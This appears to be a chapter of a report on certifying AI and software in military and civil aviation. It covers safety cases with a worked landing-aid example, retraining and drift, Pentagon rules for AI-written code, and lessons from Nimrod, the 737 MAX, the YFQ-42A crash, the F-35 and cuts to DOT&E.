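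An enemy that knew the conditions in which a recogniser fails could paint its vehicles to evade it, which is a good reason to keep some results secret. But that reason hardly applies to how many weapons have gone through senior review, how many waivers the deputy secretary has granted, or whether the tests included civilian traffic. DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive, including which weapons it has reviewed.

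Outside researchers can criticise the rules and methods, but they cannot repeat a test or check whether its images all came from a single desert. Only people with security clearances can do that, chiefly the Pentagon's own testers, congressional staff and GAO's auditors. The Pentagon could let more people check the tests without helping an enemy. It could give cleared experts from outside the programme a set of test images that the developer has never seen, and publish only whether the target recogniser met its requirement.

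## Joining the evidence in a safety case, and keeping it valid after changes

A reviewer with every test report still has to decide whether the reports together show that a system is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision. It makes a claim about the system, presents evidence, and gives an argument that the evidence supports the claim. It also states the assumptions behind the argument, for example that customers' aircraft will have the same camera as the test aircraft.

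*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal beginning of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, nearly all British military aircraft need a safety case from first concept to disposal, with a single owner at any time. The rule puts the argument first because evidence without one, however much there is, is "unexplained and therefore meaningless". Civil certification relies more on showing that a design complies with set requirements, but an applicant seeking approval for an AI component still has to fit together much the same pieces.

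### A small safety case for a landing aid

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera-based landing aid for light aircraft. The aid shows a glide path on a display while the pilot flies by eye. The company's top claim is that, in daylight and good visibility at listed airports, wrong guidance will go uncorrected on no more than one approach in a million. Seven smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would sink it |
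|---|---|---|
| 1. Believable wrong guidance is the worst failure | Analysis: a hazard assessment that pilots and engineers reviewed | Nobody overlooked a worse one, such as the display distracting pilots from other traffic |
| 2. The training and test images cover the approved conditions | Data records: origins, labels and counts for each combination | The list of conditions includes everything that affects the network |
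| 3. The network gives believable wrong guidance on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | Flight tests: 3,000 independent approaches without such an error | Customers' approaches will resemble the test approaches |
| 4. The aircraft's computer gives the same answers as the tested network, on time | Hardware tests: matching outputs and worst-case timing | Customers' aircraft have the same processor and camera |
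| 5. A monitor withdraws at least 90% of wrong guidance | Proof of its switching rule, plus 30 planted errors, all caught | The satellite position it relies on is correct |
| 6. Pilots correct at least 99% of the errors that the monitor misses | Simulator trials: 300 planted errors, all corrected | Pilots watch as closely after a year of use as they did in the trials |
| 7. Pilots use the aid only in approved conditions | Operating limits and training records | Pilots switch it off when the weather gets worse |

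Multiplying the probabilities in claims 3, 5 and 6 (1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100) gives one in a million. The company is less confident in this combined figure than in any one of the three. If all three targets are missed, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing that its target was met, the chance that at least one test does so is about 14 percent.

As with the armed drone's operator, the multiplication is also valid only if pilots catch the network's real errors as often as planted ones. Suppose that the company planted all of its errors in clear weather, but half of the real errors occur in light haze, where pilots correct only 80 percent. Pilots would then miss about 10 percent of the real errors, and wrong guidance would go uncorrected about ten times in a million approaches. The top claim would therefore be false, even though every test report was accurate.

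*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) would add another kind of evidence for claim 3. It argues that tests on images kept out of training cannot be sufficient for an assurance case, and examines the internal features computed by a network that locates runways. If engineers could show that the network locates runways by their edges and not by nearby hangars, they would have a better reason to expect it to work at a new airport.

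### Goal Structuring Notation and AMLAS

According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, safety cases used to be almost entirely prose, which was often unclear and badly organised. York's researchers developed GSN to draw the argument as a diagram. Claims, called goals, appear in boxes, with the top claim above the claims that support it. Other shapes show the strategy for splitting a goal, the evidence at the bottom, and the context and assumptions at the side. In a diagram of the landing aid's case, a reviewer could see at once that claim 5 depends on satellite positioning.

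A York team also wrote AMLAS, a method for trained components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and ends with a reusable GSN pattern that the developer fills in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete worked example for a car's automatic braking system, reports that the whole process yields 34 pieces of evidence.

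The second stage turns a safety requirement into one that a developer can measure. In one example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. The box its network draws around a pedestrian may therefore be at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The landing aid's developer might similarly limit the error in each runway corner, with a stricter limit at long range.

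AMLAS covers only the trained component, and applies mainly to networks that learn from labelled data before entering service. It would provide most of the case for claims 2 to 4. It assumes that engineers gave the component the right safety requirements, so the safety case for the whole aircraft has to justify that assumption and the remaining claims.

### Safety cases for newer kinds of AI

Developers of large general-purpose models have also begun to write safety cases, usually to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues object that these often amount to saying that testers found nothing dangerous. They argue that an aeroplane is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. They also found a published argument that cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, but doesn't explain how the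 evidence supports the claim.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer reusable templates for safety case arguments. They describe developers who have no correct answers to test against, and who instead argue that the AI does no worse than an existing system. Often that existing system was never formally certified. For a language-model adviser in a cockpit, developers might compare crews who use it with crews who use paper manuals. The comparison would be useful evidence only if both groups faced the same emergencies.

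In an October notice on AI, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) accepted that AI may bring risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case. It could not yet prescribe a solution that did not rely on the surrounding design, such as a monitor. Applicants must still include these risks and state how uncertain their estimates are. This rule is sensible because a commander learns more from a range of one error in 1,000 approaches to one in 100 than from a precise figure without enough evidence to support it.

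### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people aboard died.

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to extracts from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

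Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A hazard that destroys one aircraft every 50 years on average has a 55 percent chance of destroying none in 30 years. The Nimrods were also ageing, and the air force was using them more heavily, so their record from the early decades became less and less relevant to the safety of the aircraft in service.

According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the ministry had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with.

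He called the result "paper safety". Consultants wrote long documents that gave trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention, and auditors checked the process instead of the content. He had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort. Starting a diagram from the goal "the system is safe" also encourages its authors to look for supporting evidence rather than problems.

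Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the services to write short "risk cases" themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later rejected the risk-case idea. Ten years after the inquiry, the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) reported that people still applied the term "safety case" inconsistently and that safety case work often remained centred on equipment.

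Language models may make paper safety easier to produce. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) warns that most tools for writing safety cases rely on what the model learned in training, not on the product's own documents. The resulting arguments can have the right form and still be unsound or factually wrong. A company could generate a thousand pages in an afternoon that would take its reviewers months to check.

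### Recording doubts and inviting challenge

One reply to the Nimrod criticism is to make doubts a required part of the case. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want developers to search for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail, as systematically as they search for hazards. A defeater may show that the evidence is too weak or provide evidence that the claim is false. Developers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or record the defeater as a remaining doubt that somebody has knowingly accepted. They may also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

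Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss compares P(e|c), the chance of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, with P(e|¬c), the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the landing network fails on one hazy approach in 1,000, and the alternative is one in 100. The chance of 300 hazy approaches without a failure is 74 percent if the claim is true and 5 percent if the alternative is true, which gives a score of nearly 0.9. If 300 approaches in clear weather would be equally likely to succeed in either case, they score zero.

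Confidence scores also have limits. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that compares the number of resolved doubts with the total. A team that looked for only five doubts and resolved them all would score higher than a more diligent team that resolved 95 out of 100. One of the diligent team's five open doubts might also be fatal. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set the thresholds for sufficient confidence.

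Outside reviewers are a good defence against wishful thinking, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they usually arrive late, when changing the design is expensive. For the landing aid, it would be better to pay a second team, including pilots, to look for defeaters from the start. A pilot would probably notice sooner than a data scientist that claim 7 depends on people switching off a helpful display in bad weather.

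### Why retraining can change behaviour everywhere

Engineers can often limit the effects of a change in ordinary software. If they raise the height at which a landing-gear horn sounds from 500 feet to 600, the horn behaves differently only between those heights. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, changes parameters that the network uses to process nearly every image.

Retraining a model to correct one error can introduce another. For example, a model with two parameters might estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line, in metres, as 2a + b, where a and b are measurements from the image. On a wet runway, where a is 1 and b is 2, the estimate is 4 but the correct distance is 5. Training corrects this by changing the formula to 2.2a + 1.4b. On a dry runway, where a is 3 and b is 1, the old formula correctly gave 7, but the new one gives 8. A real network has far more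 parameters and can often correct one case without spoiling another, but its developers cannot tell whether it has done so by inspecting the network.

An improved average can hide such damage. Suppose the old network fails on 30 of 3,000 recorded approaches and the new one on 20. The new network may have corrected 22 of the old failures and introduced 12 new ones, all in snow. A pilot who flies mostly in snow would be worse off with the update.

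Evidence about an old version of a system may be worth little for the new one. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers had thoroughly checked a program for judging test results, but against the previous version of a system whose requirements had since changed slightly. Without more information about what had changed, Bloomfield and Rushby scored that evidence at zero.

### Controlling a change

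Version control comes first, because nobody can assess a change without knowing exactly what changed. For a trained component, the company needs to keep the parameters, training and test data, training program and its settings, and conversion tools, and to record the versions of the camera and processor. Lee and colleagues point out that a system's owner may not control all of this, such as when a supplier updates a language model.

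The company then works out which claims it must re-examine because of the change, a step called change-impact analysis. The landing aid's safety case makes this easier because it lists the evidence and assumptions behind each claim.

| Change | Claims to re-examine | Slowest evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New symbols on the display | 1, 6 | Trials with pilots |
| A different compiler | 4 | Hardware tests |
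| A new camera | 2, 3, 4 | Test flights |
| Retraining with images of snow | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Test flights |
| Approval for mountain airports | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | Test flights at those airports |

Developers should check claims 5 and 6 again after retraining, even though the monitor and pilot have not changed, because the new network may make errors that are harder for them to catch. Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version, should compare the two versions case by case and not only on average. Developers can also run both versions on unlabelled recordings and have experts examine the cases where they disagree. This takes little effort, but it misses errors that both versions make.

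RA 1205 requires owners to review a safety case at least every 12 months. A design change, a new way of using the aircraft, a serious airworthiness concern or an accident should also trigger a review. These rules predate most AI components but suit them well, because a change of use can invalidate the evidence for a neural network even if its parameters stay the same.

### Monitoring for drift, and limits on learning in service

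A frozen network can also become less reliable as the world around it changes, which engineers call drift. Airports repaint runways and install brighter lights, and camera lenses get scratched. Pilots' behavior also changes as they come to trust a system that rarely fails.

Companies can watch for drift by counting how often the monitor trips. Suppose it normally trips on one approach in 1,000, and a fleet flies 10,000 approaches a month. The company would expect ten trips a month and could investigate any month with 20 or more, which would happen by chance less than once in 20 years. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 20 in about half of all months, so the company would probably notice within two or three. With only 500 approaches a month, the company would expect one trip every two months and could take years to notice the same change. The count also leaves out errors the monitor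 misses, so the company should have people check a random sample of flights.

Letting each aircraft's network learn from its own flights might correct some drift, but it would create many more versions to assess. If 100 aircraft each updated their networks daily, there would be 36,500 versions a year. EASA's refusal to accept learning in service is easy to defend for now, because a company can get much of the benefit by collecting data from the fleet, retraining on the ground, and releasing one tested version to the whole fleet.

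### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

AI also writes aircraft software. Code from a language model is in one respect easier to certify than a trained network, because a person can read it, link it to requirements and test each branch. But a model can produce code much faster than people can review it.

The Pentagon set rules for AI-generated code in Instruction 8430.01, the DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction on 31 August and that it took effect on 8 September. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. All AI-generated code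 must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code.

Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. For each AI-enabled capability, they must set measurable performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep checking them in operation. The instruction doesn't cover early research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use.

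The value of a human approval depends on how thorough the review was. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 500 hours to read the 100,000 lines of code that the X-62A team changed over 21 test flights. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Puxue Tan (2026) stresses that a recorded approval does not show that the work is correct, and cites research in which both experts and novices relied too much on automation. Having a second model review the code may not help much either, because a study of more than 350 language models, also cited by Tan, found that their errors were substantially correlated.

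Tan recommends deciding, for each piece of work, how people will check the AI's output and what happens if the evidence is insufficient. He tried this on the structural analysis of part of a wing. An AI model wrote a program to draw the part, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses then looked favourable, but one planned check on the accuracy of the calculation was inconclusive. That check was not counted as a pass, and the question went to an engineer. Reviewers of AI-written flight code could follow the same rule.

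### Whether certification can be continuous

Some engineers want to replace occasional large approvals with continuous certification, in which each update automatically produces the evidence for its own approval. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe the mismatch in pace behind this idea. Armed forces buy hardware over decades, patch software over weeks or months, and may want to update AI models within hours. Christensen and colleagues note a similar mismatch in civil aviation, where developers of trained models work in repeated cycles but standards such as DO-178C call for documents at fixed stages.

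Under the Pentagon's instruction, officials who authorise software must accept standard evidence from other offices, to avoid repeating assessments, and operational testers must accept automated results that are realistic enough. Reusing evidence should save time on security checks, such as confirming that a file is the one its developer released. It is riskier for safety, because a safety case applies to a particular use. A recogniser that one office tested over desert may fail over snow. Directive 3000.09 may also require new tests after a change to an autonomous weapon anyway.

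The main objection is that people cannot renew evidence as fast as they can change code. Computers can repeat the landing aid's regression tests overnight, but two test aircraft each flying 20 approaches a day would need 75 days to repeat the 3,000 approaches behind claim 3, so a company that retrained its network every week would never finish testing one version before releasing the next.

Continuous certification is therefore plausible for changes, such as a new compiler, that reopen only claims a computer can check. It could also work for frequent retraining if a monitor limits the harm from any version of the network, so that the safety case hardly depends on the network's error rate. The landing aid's safety case does depend heavily on that error rate. Sofia and colleagues place demonstrations of incremental certification in 2027 to 2029, followed by trials under realistic operational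 conditions, so it is too early to assume that the method works for weapons.

Sometimes a company needs to release an update before all the evidence is ready. It might discover, for example, that the landing network misreads a new kind of runway light. It could first ban use of the aid at airports with those lights, which requires only a notice to pilots. It could then release the retrained version to a few aircraft, for use only in clear weather, and keep the old version ready to reload while test flights continue.

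## How rushed adoption creates risk

A company that releases an update before all the safety evidence is ready can reduce the danger by limiting where and when pilots may use it. An organisation in a hurry is tempted to drop those limits too. It may rate a failure as milder than it is, cut tests or run them alongside production, or deliver unfinished software and promise to update it. It may also lose its independent testers, or grant exceptions to a rule until the exceptions become normal. All of this has happened in aerospace, but nearly always without AI, so the cases are useful for understanding how haste weakens safety evidence but apply only indirectly to trained models.

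### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, when Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient A320. A completely new aircraft would have taken years longer, so Boeing put larger engines on the existing 737, mounted further forward and higher than the old ones. In some steep manoeuvres these engines made the nose rise too easily. Boeing therefore added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, and it contained no trained model.

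At first MCAS acted only at high speed, when the aircraft had both a high angle to the oncoming air and unusually high acceleration. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, with test flights already under way, Boeing found similar handling problems at low speed. It extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one angle sensor was now enough to trigger it. If the pilots moved the tail back and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

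Boeing did not redo the full safety analysis after this change. The US transport department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as Major, assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transport committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it, so the test crews did not face the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings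 that the pilots faced in both accidents.

The rating made a large difference to how reliable the design had to be. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have 12 failures a year at the limit for a major condition, but only one in about 830 years at the limit for a catastrophic one. Under the FAA's rule on single failures, a catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor.

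Boeing did much of the checking itself. The FAA may authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, and it has done so for decades because it could not employ enough engineers to check everything. By the end of the project it had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of the authorised employees who replied reported possible undue pressure. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. It persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had probably never heard of the system.

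After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. The FAA's own analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life of roughly 45 years, or one every three years. The second crash happened a little over four months after the first. Boeing had also delayed a smaller repair. In 2017 it discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, and it scheduled the correction for 2020.

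The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again 20 months later. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and can always be counteracted by a pilot pulling back on the control column.

### What carries over to trained components

Most of what went wrong with MCAS could happen at least as easily with a trained component. Boeing raised the authority of MCAS by changing a few numbers and conditions. A company could raise the authority of a neural network used for landing without changing the network, by connecting its output to the autopilot. The accuracy figures would stay the same, so the change might look small, but the company should reopen the hazard assessment after any increase in authority.

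Boeing tested how pilots would respond to an isolated fault in MCAS, its flight-control software, and a company that tests crews by planting similarly isolated errors in an AI component may make the same mistake. Delegating certification work to the manufacturer is probably a greater problem for AI than it was for MCAS, because regulators have fewer experts on trained models than on flight controls and will depend more on what the manufacturer chooses to tell them.

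Other lessons from the 737 MAX crashes do not transfer to neural networks. Once investigators had the flight recorders, engineers could find and rewrite the flawed rules in MCAS, which they could not do with a network. A network might also push the nose down when every sensor is working. The crashes are weak evidence that trained models are more dangerous than ordinary code, since MCAS was ordinary code that had passed the usual checks, and 346 people died. Limiting how hard a function can push, as the MCAS repair did, is useful for both kinds of component because engineers do not need to know why the function is pushing.

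### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A uncrewed combat jet crashed shortly after take-off from the company's airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a joint review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president, David Alexander, attributed the fault to a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

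Neither account mentions a trained model. The OECD incident database entry *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026) calls the crash a malfunction of the AI system, but a computer generated that text before the review had found the cause. On the evidence so far, the crash was caused by an ordinary software fault in an aircraft that may also carry AI.

The General Atomics CCA drone resumed flights on 20 May, after a crash and a software change. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the project was set up to learn even by "failing forward". He said the response to the crash validated the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", meaning that the Air Force would rather lose aircraft in testing than in combat.

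The crash partly supports him. It was expensive but killed no one, and it exposed a fault that might otherwise have appeared in service. His claim that the team had "pushed the envelope", quoted in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026), is less convincing, because an autopilot needs a correct weight on every take-off, even a gentle one. Engineers can often find such a fault on the ground by loading the aircraft in different ways, weighing it, and comparing the result with the autopilot's figure. The public accounts don't mention whether anyone did this. The estimate also has to stay correct in flight, since releasing a missile changes the aircraft's weight and balance almost instantly.

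The Air Force awarded production contracts on 17 June, four weeks after flights resumed and four months ahead of schedule. General Atomics and its rival Anduril, whose jet is the YFQ-44A, are to deliver at least 150 aircraft between them by the end of the decade. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, Helfrich said the crash was not a factor in the decision. That is defensible if he meant that one corrected fault was no reason to reject a design, but it would be worrying if he meant that the crash gave no information about how thoroughly the company had tested its autopilot.

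The Air Force is buying the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft, and any trained models would probably be in that software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) says three suppliers will compete in two six-month phases, with a winner chosen in summer 2027. The production aircraft will have roughly the same designs as the prototypes, and Alexander said in June that manufacturing was already well under way. The aircraft will therefore be in production about a year before the software supplier is chosen.

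This arrangement lets the Air Force replace poor software without redesigning the jet, and it plans a large comparison of the available products after three years. But flight hours with one supplier's software are weak evidence about another's, and the airframe determines the sensors, the cooling and much of the computing power. If safety tests later show that the winning software needs a second kind of sensor to check its targets, the Air Force will have to modify aircraft it already owns or accept a weaker check.

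The programme has not slowed. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that both types left Nevada in early December for their first large exercise with crewed fighters, and that the Air Force is aiming for at least 500 such aircraft by 2032.

### Building F-35s before testing them

Overlapping production with testing is called concurrency. It keeps factories busy and delivers aircraft sooner if the tests go well, but if they reveal problems, the customer owns a growing number of aircraft that need changes. The F-35 fighter is the best-documented case, though as far as published reports show, its problems come from conventional hardware and software.

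The newest F-35s have an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), with new computers, memory and cockpit displays. When its software proved unstable, deliveries stopped for about a year and finished jets went into storage. The F-35 programme office, the armed services and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, then agreed to restart deliveries with a cut-down version of the software that lacked some combat functions already working on older jets, on the promise that updates would restore them.

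*F-35 Lightning II*, by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions, reports that the US services had accepted 158 jets with the upgrade by the end of September 2025. None of them was capable of combat, and none had completed dedicated operational testing. DOT&E had warned a year earlier that the programme had not adequately planned to finish this testing before field units received the aircraft.

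The software for the older jets shows how a plan to update later can slow down.

| Software version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | First test flight to release | All planned functions delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months | No |

In the 2025 fiscal year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing. Retraining a neural network poses a worse risk of breaking functions that used to work.

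Despite the haste, F-35 deliveries in 2024 were an average of 238 days late, and the Pentagon kept paying incentive fees for on-time delivery, according to GAO. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts the wider modernisation effort at least five years behind its original schedule and more than $6 billion over its original cost. The share of Air Force F-35s able to perform all their missions fell from 54 percent in 2021 to 28.5 percent in 2025. Air Force officials attribute part of the latest fall to new jets accepted with unfinished software, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*.

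Most of the harm so far has been to budgets and readiness, partly because commanders know these jets cannot fight and can plan around them. A trained recogniser that the Pentagon accepted unfinished might be harder to handle safely. A pilot can easily tell when a function is missing, but a recogniser that is unreliable in snow still displays an answer.

### Fewer people to check

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limits the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, and immediately ends any of its work that the law does not require or that others already do. Hegseth argued that such work slowed the deployment of weapons. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office previously had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, so it was to lose about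 half its staff and nearly two thirds of its civilians.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the cut "will cost service members' lives and waste taxpayer dollars" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Congress had created the office in 1983 because it feared that the services were not testing their weapons adequately. A Senate committee later asked for an audit of the reorganisation, and GAO delivered it in *Weapon Systems Testing* on 30 June 2026.

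The cut left every required test in place. The services still carry out operational tests, and DOT&E still approves the plans for major programmes and reports on the results, but its staff can't examine them as closely. At the end of September 2025 the office had 173 systems to oversee. With 45 people, that is nearly four systems each, compared with fewer than two with the earlier staff. They can still read every test report, but will have less time to question the test data, for example when all the target images come from one desert.

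DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office published 28 system evaluations that year. In ten of them, it lacked the data for a full assessment because the evaluation came from early fielding or early testing. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could judge, it found four effective, or 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. The drop may be due to chance, since a result at least this poor would occur about one year in five even if nothing had changed. The office judged 62 percent of the testing it reviewed to be adequate, much as in earlier years. Immature software was among the common problems.

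These figures cannot show whether the staff cuts did harm. Most of the tests that produced them began before the cuts, and a smaller office may find fewer faults, which would make the weapons look better.

DOT&E now wants to merge the manufacturers' tests, the services' development tests and the operational tests as far as possible, and to use data from all of them. This should expose many faults while they are still cheap to correct, but it also means that more of the evidence will come from the company that wants the contract. An independent tester without enough staff to repeat part of the company's test on new data has to take the company's word, roughly as the FAA did with MCAS.

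### Waivers and the cost of saying no

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the standard example of an exception that became routine. Engineers had found hot gas damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. In 1985 NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar before every flight. In January 1986, on the 25th shuttle mission, a seal failed and all seven people aboard died.

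Managers had treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. But even if the chance of disaster had been one in 25 per flight, there would have been a 38 percent chance that the first 24 flights all succeeded. A waiver is most dangerous when it seems to work, because each uneventful flight makes the next waiver easier to grant. The people who trusted the Nimrod because it had flown for 30 years reasoned in much the same way.

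Two sets of orders in 2026 made it easier for US officials to approve military technology or harder for them to refuse it. The first was the Pentagon's AI acceleration strategy in January. *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy* (Machi, 2026) describes the strategy's aim as faster adoption of AI across all military functions. The strategy calls for the department to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of public release. It also sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law, and lists testing and certification among the areas where the board may find obstacles.

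Thirty days is enough to run a new model through thousands of stored questions or images, but it is very little time for a trial in which operators have to catch 300 planted errors, or for a team acting as the enemy to study the model and find ways to fool it. The deadline is therefore reasonable for a program that summarises documents, but much less so for one that suggests targets. The board's power to waive rules also matters for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute.

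The second set concerned counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a memorandum of 28 September requires reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. A task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all the weapon safety reviews. The memorandum also calls for a single approval process that cuts security authorisation from months to days or weeks, but only for systems already tested and validated. According to Vincent, Hegseth told officials in a corrected version dated 5 November to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

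As reported, neither version removes a test. Sharing hazard assessments should save much repeated work, since a weapon's explosives are the same at every base. But the surroundings vary, and these weapons are partly for bases and infrastructure inside the United States. An assessment made at an empty range is a poor guide to the risks at a base beside an airport, where a recogniser might mistake a light aircraft for a drone.

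The larger effect is probably on the reviewers. A safety board that refuses a weapon now has to report the refusal as a risk, but a board that approves one apparently doesn't have to record what it did not check. Even a careful official will therefore lean towards approval. The department could correct this with little extra work by requiring every approval to include a "risk of action" entry that lists the missing evidence and names who agreed to proceed without it.

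### When speed is the safer choice

Slow approval can also cause deaths. Auto GCAS had passed extensive tests by 2010, but the Air Force did not begin to install it until September 2014. From then until 2022, it saved about 1.5 F-16s a year. At that rate, the four-year delay may have led to the loss of about six aircraft and the deaths of several pilots. Slow approval of counter-drone weapons could do similar harm if hostile drones reach bases in the meantime.

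Manufacturers make a broader version of this argument. A month before the YFQ-42A crash, Alexander said that if the Air Force waited five to eight years to bring uncrewed fighters into combat, "they'll be too late", according to Defaiya's *GA-ASI President* (2026). His company sells the aircraft, but he could still be right about the length of the wait.

Suppose that testing a new defensive weapon would delay it by three months, that three people would die because of the delay, and that the test has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people. The test would save ten lives on average and lose three, so it is worth doing. If the fault would kill only five people, the test would save half a life on average, and the weapon should be deployed immediately. Nobody has precise figures like these, but an official who counts the deaths from delay should also have to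 estimate the deaths from faults that testing could have found.

The argument for learning by losing prototypes is strong when nobody is in danger, the team learns of every fault, and it can still change the design. The April crash met these conditions fairly well because no pilot was aboard, the crash was almost certain to be reported, and the aircraft was a prototype. The same crash in 2030, with a loaded jet taking off near a town and dozens of others running identical software, would meet almost none of them.

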